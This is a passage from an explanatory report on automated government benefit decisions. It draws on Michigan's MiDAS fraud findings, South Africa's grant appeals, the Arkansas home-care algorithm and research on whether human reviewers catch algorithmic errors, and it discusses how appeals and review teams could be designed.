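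He could appeal to an administrative law judge if he learned of the finding in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed in 2014 to properly notify people it accused of fraud, which kept them from appealing on time. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, then found fraud by default when they did not reply. Even people who received a notice might have struggled to answer it. The auditor said the agency needed to explain better why it thought a claimant had given false information, according to the Associated Press (2017).

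For some people, the first clear sign was that the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages. Carr describes claimants who lost homes and vehicles or went bankrupt. Some still failed credit checks years later.

Judges upheld the computer's fraud findings in just 8 percent of the appeals they heard, according to the Associated Press. They dismissed the fraud case in 64 percent and told the agency to look again in another 22 percent. Carr reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. A claimant might win for that reason alone, but only after taking time off work and travelling to the hearing. An advocate interviewed for FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) called these trips "a big waste of time".

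They also had to wait. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. It had begun to grow in June 2013, a few months before MiDAS started, so the software cannot fully explain it.

After the agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it reviewed the old ones. The press and the agency have since published several error rates because they counted different groups of cases. The most quoted rate, 93 percent, comes from a first batch that the agency re-reviewed with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a lower interim figure, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment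 agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final results.

| Findings reversed | Which findings | Number of cases | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | First batch, decided by computer alone | 20,965 of 22,427 | December 2016 |
| 47.5% | Interim batch, with some human involvement | 6,872 of 14,454 | May 2017 |
| 85% | All unappealed findings decided by computer alone | About 34,200 of 40,195 | August 2017 |
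| 44% | All unappealed findings that an investigator also handled | About 9,900 of 22,589 | August 2017 |
| 70% | Both August 2017 groups together | About 44,000 of 62,784 | August 2017 |

The 85 percent figure is the best single measure of how the computer did by itself, because it covers the largest group. A "92 percent error rate" also circulates, but it counts every appeal the agency did not win outright as an error, including those that judges merely sent back.

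These rates don't measure how many people owed nothing, because in most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered because the penalty for fraud could be four times the debt. In other cases there was no overpayment, because the person had not earned the reported wages during the weeks of the claim. Quarterly averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in the interim batch. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice as proof of undeclared work.

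The 44 percent figure is troubling because an investigator had handled every one of those cases, yet the agency withdrew almost half of the findings when it reviewed them again. The next section covers why people defer to a machine's output.

The appeal channel played a fairly small part in correcting the errors. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while in another 62,784 cases the accused had never appealed. (The agency counted 49,910 people, since some had more than one case.) Most of the wrongly accused therefore got relief only because the agency reopened cases that nobody had appealed. It did so after critical audits, lawsuits and pressure from politicians such as US Representative Sander Levin, whose demand for a full review appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency refunded about $20.8 million.

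Refunds did not cover a foreclosure or a ruined credit record, so in 2015 claimants also sued for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that they could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. In January 2024, almost nine years after the case began, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each on average. Carr notes that many claimants had already spent their earlier refunds on legal fees for their appeals.

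### South Africa: an appeal without new evidence

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The government's April 2022 rules required people to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) ran every application through two automated checks. One searched government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other measured how much money had entered the applicant's bank account that month.

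A total above R624 disqualified the applicant, even if the money was a loan or cash held for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). If the two checks disagreed, SASSA went by the bank check.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The automated checks cannot account for all of that drop, because the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (a legal challenge later raised it to R624). Still, researchers at the University of Cape Town had warned in 2021 that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and estimated that the checks wrongly rejected about 35 percent of eligible people.

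A rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, to an Independent Tribunal whose members the minister appoints. The Citizen, a South African newspaper, describes them as professionals from outside SASSA and the department. They could reverse a decision, but the applicant could not give them any information that SASSA had not received with the original application. The application form had no place to upload extra documents. A woman whose sister had lent her R700 could not show the tribunal a message from the sister explaining the loan.

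At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the state's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, described how the process was supposed to work (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). He said SASSA tells applicants why it rejected them, they correct their details in the relevant database, and the tribunal then checks that database to see if they qualified. A former student who still appears on the student-aid register therefore has to get a different public body to update its records first. Until it does, the tribunal will find the same entry that SASSA found.

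Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two groups that brought the case, told the court that the tribunal receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99 percent of them. He called that "a massive red flag" and said that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. These are an advocate's figures, and a high refusal rate could also mean that most people who appeal do not qualify. John Mokoele, the official in charge of appeals, gave roughly that explanation to The Citizen, saying that better data checks had excluded many appellants. But a tribunal that consults the same records used in the first decision will usually agree with it, right or wrong, so the refusal rate is very weak evidence of how many refusals were correct.

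The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023, supporting their case with sworn statements from people the system had wrongly excluded. The High Court judge, Twala (2025), ruled for them on almost every point in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, striking down the online-only rule and both automated checks. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating them. The Treasury had defended the bank check partly by arguing that people it wrongly excluded could appeal. But the government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow, and the judge removed the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.

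Even after approval, between 10 and 15 percent of applicants went unpaid in any given month. Twala gave SASSA four months to produce a plan for fixing this. The government had asked for about two years to carry out the court's orders, which Twala considered too long for people "who do not know where their next meal will come from".

They are still waiting. Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, allAfrica reported, and under South African law an appeal ordinarily suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026 and had not ruled by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The government has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.

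The government's main argument on appeal is that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Most of that argument concerns the size of the grant and who should get it, which has more to do with budgets than appeals. Van Eeden's other point is directly relevant to human fallbacks. The online system reaches 15 million people a month, and he said the department's staff could never do the same. He is probably right about first decisions, and that is a good reason to automate them, but it does not explain why a person appealing should be unable to submit a bank statement. Hearing a million appeals properly would take a large staff, though a system with fewer wrong refusals would also produce fewer appeals.

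### Five recurring defects

These channels failed in five ways, though no single case clearly shows all of them.

| Defect | Robodebt | MiDAS | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is hard to reach | Yes: people needed years-old pay records | Yes: notices failed to reach people in time | Yes: online only |
| The reviewer cannot change the result | No: the tribunal set debts aside | No: judges rarely upheld findings | Partly: the tribunal has the power but cannot hear new evidence |
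| Review repeats the same data check | Not at the tribunal | Partly: investigators relied on the same quarterly wages | Yes |
| No clock runs for the agency | Yes for the policy; not shown for single appeals | Yes: a backlog of 26,000 | Yes for payment; less clear for appeals |
| Nothing flows back to the system | Yes | Yes, until audits and lawsuits | Yes: applicants had to correct the databases |

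The second row is surprising because most of the laws in the previous section focus on a reviewer's authority to overrule the software, yet the reviewers in Australia and Michigan had that authority and used it. Robodebt continued because no one had to apply a tribunal's reasoning to later cases. In Michigan, judges could help only the people whose cases reached them.

South Africa's tribunal shows how an agency can take away most of a reviewer's usefulness without reducing the reviewer's formal power to decide. Even a careful and independent reviewer can do little if the applicant can add nothing and the reviewer sees only the database entry. Changing the evidence rule alone would make a large difference, which may be why the government gave up defending the rule.

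The most important time limits in these cases applied to the claimants. People in Michigan who appealed late lost their chance to contest a fraud finding, and South Africans have 90 days to object. The agencies faced no comparable deadlines for paying an approved grant or withdrawing a faulty calculation.

The lack of feedback probably did the most damage, because it let one mistake reach hundreds of thousands of people. In all three countries, evidence of a systematic fault was available early in tribunal rulings, judges' dismissals and research on stale data. Courts, auditors and the press eventually forced the governments to respond. These cases are famous because the systems failed so badly. An agency that fixed its matching rule after ten successful appeals would not have attracted a Royal Commission, so these cases cannot show how many other agencies have the same defects.

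### The OECD's eight countries

The closest thing to an international count comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of the Digital Government Outlook, reports that 8 of 36 member countries (22 percent) have "citizen-complaint mechanisms or other means of gathering feedback" on government AI. The survey covered central governments in 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part.

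That definition is much broader than a right of appeal in one way and narrower in another. The OECD treats these mechanisms as a way to engage the people who use a service, and suggests them as an easy opportunity for governments that have done little to engage users. It gives the example of Estonia, where every public service provider must offer a feedback form for its online services. Such a form can meet the definition even if nobody who reads it can restore a payment. Conversely, a country could have strong appeal rights in its general administrative law and still report no mechanism for gathering feedback on AI. People may therefore be able to challenge an automated decision in more than eight countries, and may not be able to do so effectively in those eight.

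The same chapter also reports that only 11 of the 36 countries audit their AI systems after putting them into use. That figure is a better indicator of whether the people who run the systems learn about errors. In Michigan, a state audit revealed how rarely judges upheld the computer's fraud findings.

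## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

People who check a machine's output catch some of its errors, but in most studies they also miss many and change some outputs that were correct. Michigan's agency later withdrew a smaller share of the fraud findings that investigators had handled than of those its computer had made alone. The investigators may have dropped many weak accusations before they became findings, or they may have received stronger cases to begin with. The cases were not assigned at random, so comparing the two rates does not measure how much the investigators helped. Experiments make it easier to measure what a reviewer adds, because researchers control who sees the machine's advice and can compare the choices of people who see it with those of people who don't.

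### The argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have made human oversight a central safeguard without checking that people can provide it. By oversight he means a person judging a particular output when the software produces it, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on two controversial kinds of risk score. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

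He then asks whether people can do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone give token approval. Discretion gives staff power, but in the studies he cites, people often rejected the software's good advice and accepted its bad advice. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that reviewers can overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant evidence. Judges and other officials in high-stakes settings can usually overrule it already. Explaining the software has not helped people use its predictions better, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

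Green argues that if reviewers can't provide the protection, requiring them does harm. The requirement reassures the public, so a faulty system gets less scrutiny, and it leaves a junior employee to take the blame when something goes wrong. His main example is a Detroit case, the first known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a faulty facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

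Courts can make a similar mistake. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it must never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it must be good enough to justify that influence.

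The point about blame would hold even if reviewers were excellent, because careful checking can make it harder to question whether an agency should have bought the system at all. How well reviewers check is an empirical question. Green thinks their corrections often make things worse, which is a stronger claim than that they are careless.

A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works, because reviewers improve accuracy only if they are right in more than half of their disagreements with the software. Suppose software decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 right, and a reviewer changes ten of the decisions. If the software was wrong in three of those ten, the reviewer fixes three errors and introduces seven, leaving 86 correct. Judges in several US jurisdictions have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and have often treated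 Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Experiments with professionals

Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research finding that London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Walter (2023) describes an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify incorrect recommendations or improve on them.

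*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would let a discriminatory system discriminate. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. They then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each person's gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both gender and nationality.

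In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair software's recommendations, and 477 saw the generic software's. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well. The researchers warned those who saw the generic software's recommendations that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

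Despite the warning, they followed the advice about as much as the group with the fair software did. Neither group followed it closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

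The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair software and turned into discrimination against women with the generic software. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce nationality bias. This is a problem for anyone supervising reviewers, because each person disagreed with the software often and would not have looked like a rubber stamp, even though the group's choices moved toward its recommendations.

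The experiment is limited evidence about government because its jobs and loans were low-stakes stand-ins for private-sector decisions, and nobody could interview an applicant or ask for another document. But much of what 13 participants said in follow-up interviews and workshops would be familiar in a public office. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases as well.

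### People follow advice they already agree with

The professionals' own preferences affected their choices with or without software to help them. Gaudeul and colleagues connect this to earlier research on selective reliance, including two experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

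The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term *selective adherence* for people's tendency to follow advice when it fits what they already believe about a group.

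The finding on automation bias doesn't show that reviewers catch the machine's errors, because someone who trusts a bad algorithm and a bad expert equally has no bias towards machines but still makes a bad decision. Selective adherence is probably more worrying for a claimant, since a reviewer could give a fraud flag less scrutiny when it concerns someone they already distrust.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way may well reject a foolish one, but would also reject a sound one that contradicted a prejudice.

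### One override in a hundred in Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of data, some of them from an interview. Clerks had to fit each person's answers into fixed lists, including one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. About 30 percent of people were placed in the third category, for those facing serious difficulties, and in practice received little help.

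The software was supposed to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse the category it chose. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They rarely did so mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

Clerks should rarely overrule a system that is nearly always right, so an override rate of 1 percent does not by itself show that they are missing errors. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office found this system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in a government evaluation 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Many clerks were probably accepting categories from a tool that their own office considered useless.

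The rate may also understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who chose one of the 22 options with a particular category in mind would have affected the result without overriding anything. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many offices the computer effectively decided, that in others its category was one part of a broader assessment, and that in some cases staff might adjust a decision to meet the jobseeker's expectations. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system published in July 2025, attributes the quality of oversight to four kinds of factors: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had focused on the reviewer's cognitive limits, which would be a poor explanation for why two offices used the same software so differently.

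The clerk's check mattered more because people could not appeal their category, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data the scheme could use. The government then abolished it.

### Child welfare staff who overrode wrong scores

The main evidence that reviewers do catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the county's software predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Staff see the score and decide whether to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff overrode many of the software's errors, as Green acknowledges.

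This study deserves weight because the staff were making real decisions about real families. It rules out the most pessimistic view, that people cannot correct software at all. However, it covers one tool in one county, and the staff caught many of the errors but not all. Green contrasts it with research in which a system's mistakes made experts' judgements worse. It would be useful to know what the Allegheny staff had that the Polish clerks and the radiologists lacked.

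### What helps reviewers notice and correct errors

Having information that didn't come from the machine probably helps reviewers catch its errors. An Allegheny screener, for example, has the report about the child as well as the score. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately limited the software to facts that the professionals could also see, so participants could disagree with it but had no extra information about the applicant. Independent information is not enough on its own, though, because the radiologists could see the mammogram itself and were still misled.

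The kind of error probably matters too. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is made. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. The mistaken match in the fictional Ana Ruiz's case was easier to spot, since a caseworker with both identity numbers could compare them. Green's pessimism therefore applies more strongly to a fraud risk score than to a wage match, provided the caseworker can open the records and has time to read them.

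The evidence that lack of time affects reviews is weaker. Polish clerks had little time and rarely overrode the system, but this is only one system, and fear of supervisors could also explain the low rate. Time probably makes some difference, since checking a record takes longer than clicking "accept".

Accountability can make a reviewer more or less willing to override the machine. Polish clerks took a personal risk when they overrode the computer, but not when they followed it. EDPS describes the same fear among reviewers who worry that the machine will turn out to have been right. Allegheny's policy required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, which could easily have discouraged staff, but they still corrected many errors. Such requirements probably matter less than how a supervisor reacts to an override that turns out badly, and whether anyone ever questions a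 reviewer for agreeing with a wrong output.

Reviewers may also do better if they see the file before the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation improved the combined result. A caseworker who has read Ruiz's file and found no sign of a job will wonder where $2,900 a month came from, while one who starts with "income $2,900" may read everything else in that light. The technique does less to prevent selective adherence caused by reviewers' own prejudices, because someone who has already decided that a claimant is dishonest will find a fraud flag convincing.

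Explaining the software to reviewers has worked less well than lawmakers might expect. In some of the experiments Green reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. The EU's AI Act and the UK regulator's draft guidance both call for reviewers to understand the system's limits. That is reasonable, but an agency that can afford only one improvement would probably do better to give its reviewers the source records.

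### Newer software and rarer errors

The tools in these studies are old. The Polish system ended in 2019, the radiology experiment dates from 2023, and the Joint Research Centre used small statistical models trained on 528 people. These tools produced categories, grades or scores. A *language model*, software trained to produce text, can write a fluent assessment of a claim, with reasons. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that people increasingly struggle to tell whether such persuasive output is correct, and that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

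The older results may therefore understate the problem for agencies that adopt these models. If a model summarises a 60-page file, a reviewer who reads only the summary has no independent information, even if they could easily open the file. A reviewer who sees one wrong output a month also has less reason to look for the next than one who sees five a day. But a more accurate system harms fewer people. As software improves, a reviewer has to be better to add anything, because the software will be right in a larger share of disagreements.

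### Reviewing a decision after someone objects

Nearly all this evidence concerns a human in the loop, whose job differs from an appeal reviewer's. Green also criticizes review after the decision. He argues that it leaves the burden on people who have already been harmed, that many of them lack the means or knowledge to request it, and that a remedy can be slow. The people who never contested their Robodebt or Michigan debts are good evidence for all three points. He also thinks appeal reviewers are unlikely to improve most decisions, but he is extrapolating from studies of people who judged outputs that nobody had yet disputed.

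A match that a claimant disputes is much more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. Suppose that the March run at Ruiz's agency produced 30,000 matches, including the 600 that paired claimants with strangers. Only 2 percent are wrong, so a caseworker who checks 50 matches a day will see about one bad match a day, and one who approves nearly everything will be right 98 percent of the time. But 40 of the 45 matches that claimants disputed were wrong, so a reviewer who upheld nearly all of them would soon be noticed making mistakes. Objections also help reviewers find the error. A claimant who writes "I have never worked in a warehouse" gives the reviewer a specific fact to check, which an approval screen doesn't.

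An appeal comes after the agency has acted, so a reversal means admitting a mistake and perhaps paying money back. If the reviewer works in the same office as the person who approved the decision, disagreeing may be uncomfortable. Appeals also lose much of their advantage if the reviewer sees only what the first official saw.

The field data fit this account, although they cannot prove it. Michigan's judges expected evidence for an accusation of fraud and rarely upheld the computer's findings. South Africa's grant tribunal repeats the original database check and, by the opposing lawyer's count, refuses nearly every appeal. The two systems had different error rates and different people appealing, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' skill. But an experiment in which people see little besides a recommendation is much more like the South African tribunal than a Michigan hearing, so its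 results give reason to doubt the tribunal but only weak reason to doubt the judges.

### Testing the reviewers before using the software

Green does not want agencies to remove the human and let the software run alone, or to go back to deciding everything by hand. He would require an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The agency must first show that software is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software has proved in open, rigorous tests:

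- If the decision needs little judgement and the software is trustworthy, the software may decide mostly or entirely by itself.
- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and may use the software only if studies show that it improves their decisions.

Ruiz's wage match would be a mixed case. Applying an income limit takes little judgement, but software that cannot tell two women apart is not trustworthy. Her agency would have to keep people in charge and show that the match helped them.

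An agency that wants people and software to work together must also produce evidence that the people can do their job. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, which are quick and cheap and can reveal obvious failures. The agency should then test the officials who will use the system, and keep monitoring them after it starts, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would publish its case, and could use the system only after the public or an elected body had approved it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Walter similarly argues, in discussing the AI Act, that human monitors should be used only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

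One objection to such a test is that it would be slow and expensive, and that a laboratory is not much like a busy office. Volunteers looking at invented files have no supervisor to fear, so the test might have missed that fear, which was one of the main reasons Polish clerks accepted the computer's categories. Later monitoring would help with that, so passing the first test should not count as permanent approval. As a cheaper precaution, EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is making the decisions and design its safeguards accordingly.

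A basic test need not cost much, either. Ruiz's agency could give 20 caseworkers 100 old matches, including ten it knows are wrong, and count how many errors they catch and how many good matches they reject. It could let half the caseworkers see the identity numbers, and repeat the test on a day with a normal workload. For the review team, it could add a claimant's letter to each file. If reviewers catch nine of the ten errors with the identity numbers and two without them, the agency would know to provide them before anyone loses a month's rent.

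## Who must be on the review team, and what must they be able to do?

A caseworker who could see both identity numbers would have corrected Ana Ruiz's record in minutes, but many errors are harder to find. In Arkansas, the nurses who assessed disabled people could neither explain nor change the hours of home care that the state's software allotted. The faults in that software became known only after lawyers sued.

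### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who bathe, dress and feed disabled people in their own homes. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services switched to software that used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed number of hours, from six to 81 a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, according to the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017).

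By May 2016 the formula had reduced hours of care for 47 percent of recipients and raised them for 43 percent, and state officials argued that it was less arbitrary than leaving the decision to individual nurses. But the seven people who sued in state court had, by their own count, lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals. A month before the change, the department had written to recipients that their programme would have a new name but their services would stay the same.

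The first fault emerged in a separate federal case. The plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, was a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia whose hours had fallen from 46 to 35. At the October 2016 trial, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who designed the algorithm, to work out a category from an assessment. Fries found that the software had put Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016).

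The Markup (2020) reported that the litigation also revealed that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor accepted that it had made a coding mistake with cerebral palsy. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error, because the vendor had used a version of the algorithm that New York also used, but he estimated that it left about 19 percent of recipients worse off.

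The department's own appeals process had caught none of this. By De Liban's count, only nine of the 196 people who appealed before the federal ruling won, most of them on procedural grounds. An appeals officer who sees a correctly completed assessment with a tier next to it has no obvious reason to doubt the tier. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), De Liban says the state had used the algorithm for over a year and a half before anyone on its staff could explain how it worked. De Liban was the state's opponent, but the claim is easy to believe, because it took the designer's testimony to show that Jacobs was in the wrong category.

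The courts did not examine the software's accuracy either. The federal judge ruled that the department had given Jacobs inadequate notice of the reasons for the cut, rejected her claim that it lacked clear standards, and left her claims about the hearing process undecided, according to Justia's docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). In 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the formula because it had not given the public enough notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The lawyers won on grounds that would have applied equally to a flawless algorithm. A scientist who had the assessment in front of him found the fault.

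A ruling about notice also leaves an agency free to try again. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Womack (2019) explains that the injunction ended after the department adopted a new rule. The federal case alone had taken 378.9 hours of lawyers' time and led to an award of $83,787 in fees and costs, which the court made after Jacobs had died.

In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another system. A nurse from the contractor Optum asks the questions, an algorithm assigns a tier, and a department nurse sends the notice that opens the right to appeal, according to CounselStack's *Elder v. Putnam*. Appeals remained a problem under the new software. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by De Liban's organisation TechTonic Justice, says the system found 30 percent of people ineligible for any care and many lost their care before they could appeal. The state settled with De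 Liban's clients for almost $500,000 and agreed to repair the appeals process, give better reasons and track key statistics.

### A role for each kind of error

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a government system can reach a wrong decision. The data about a person may be inaccurate, incomplete or irrelevant. The software may fail to follow the law, or it may have learned from poor data. Staff may misread a recommendation. A statistical tool will get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job properly. Few people could spot all of these errors, so an agency should choose reviewers who together can spot the ones its system could make.

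| Kind of error | Example | Who can find it | When the team needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the person is wrong or missing | Another woman's wages on Ruiz's file | A caseworker, or a clinician if the facts are medical | Every case |
| The software's rule differs from the law | Robodebt's income averaging | A lawyer | On call |
| The data or code is faulty | Cerebral palsy in Arkansas | A technical analyst | On call |
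| The claimant cannot understand or answer the letter | A claimant with dementia, or one who reads little English | An access specialist, such as an interpreter or disability adviser | A quick check in every case, help on call |

Reviewers need medical knowledge to spot some factual errors. De Liban came across an assessor who had recorded no foot problems for someone because they were an amputee. A clerk checking the form for completeness would accept that answer, but a nurse would notice that it was useless for deciding how much help the person needed.

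The lawyer compares the software's rule with the statute. Landau and colleagues argue that if a statute guarantees medically necessary care, the factors in the software cannot be the only way to show necessity. A claimant must be able to put other relevant facts before the reviewer.

The access specialist is the easiest role to leave out, because people who cannot use the appeals process rarely appear in it. The federal court had to appoint someone to act for Jacobs. An agency could identify such needs much earlier by asking everyone who objects, preferably by phone, whether they need an interpreter, a different format or someone to speak for them. In a simple case, the caseworker can ask this without a specialist.

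Putting the lawyer and the analyst on call saves money, but a busy caseworker may avoid calling them if doing so would delay a file. The agency therefore needs to specify when caseworkers must call them. It might require a call to the analyst whenever the software's result does not follow from the source records, or when reviewers have reversed three decisions for the same reason, and a call to the lawyer whenever a claimant disputes the rule behind the decision. In Arkansas, nobody could have applied the first trigger without a way to recalculate a tier by hand, so part of the analyst's job is to give caseworkers one.

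### Opening a review and overturning a decision

Ruiz should not have to prove her whole case before anyone looks at it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards of evidence. Under the triggering standard, a person only has to show a serious possibility of error, and the agency must then investigate. Under the overturn standard, the evidence must be strong enough to reverse the decision.

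When Ruiz writes that she has never worked in a warehouse, she meets the standard for triggering a review but not the standard for overturning the decision, since someone concealing a warehouse job would write the same thing. An agency that refuses to open her file until she sends payslips is applying the higher standard before the review has begun. Once she has raised a serious doubt, the agency should find the evidence to settle it.

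What would be enough to overturn a decision? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat an automated decision as the product of three things: the data recorded about a person, a model's estimate based on those data, and a threshold. A fraud system might flag anyone whose estimated probability of fraud is above 0.7. They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an agency to reverse a decision by its own standards:

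- The recorded data are wrong, and the correct data would give a different result. Ruiz's wage record is an example.
- The system left out a fact that outweighs the ones it used. A claimant flagged for working night shifts might have hospital records showing that she was in intensive care at the time.
- Other models with equally good support disagree. If three equally accurate models put a claimant's risk at 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58, she is under suspicion only because of which model the agency happened to choose.

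An agency would probably resist the third kind, arguing that it has to use some model and that different models will always give different results for some people near the threshold. That argument is reasonable for a random audit but weak as a justification for cutting off someone's income.

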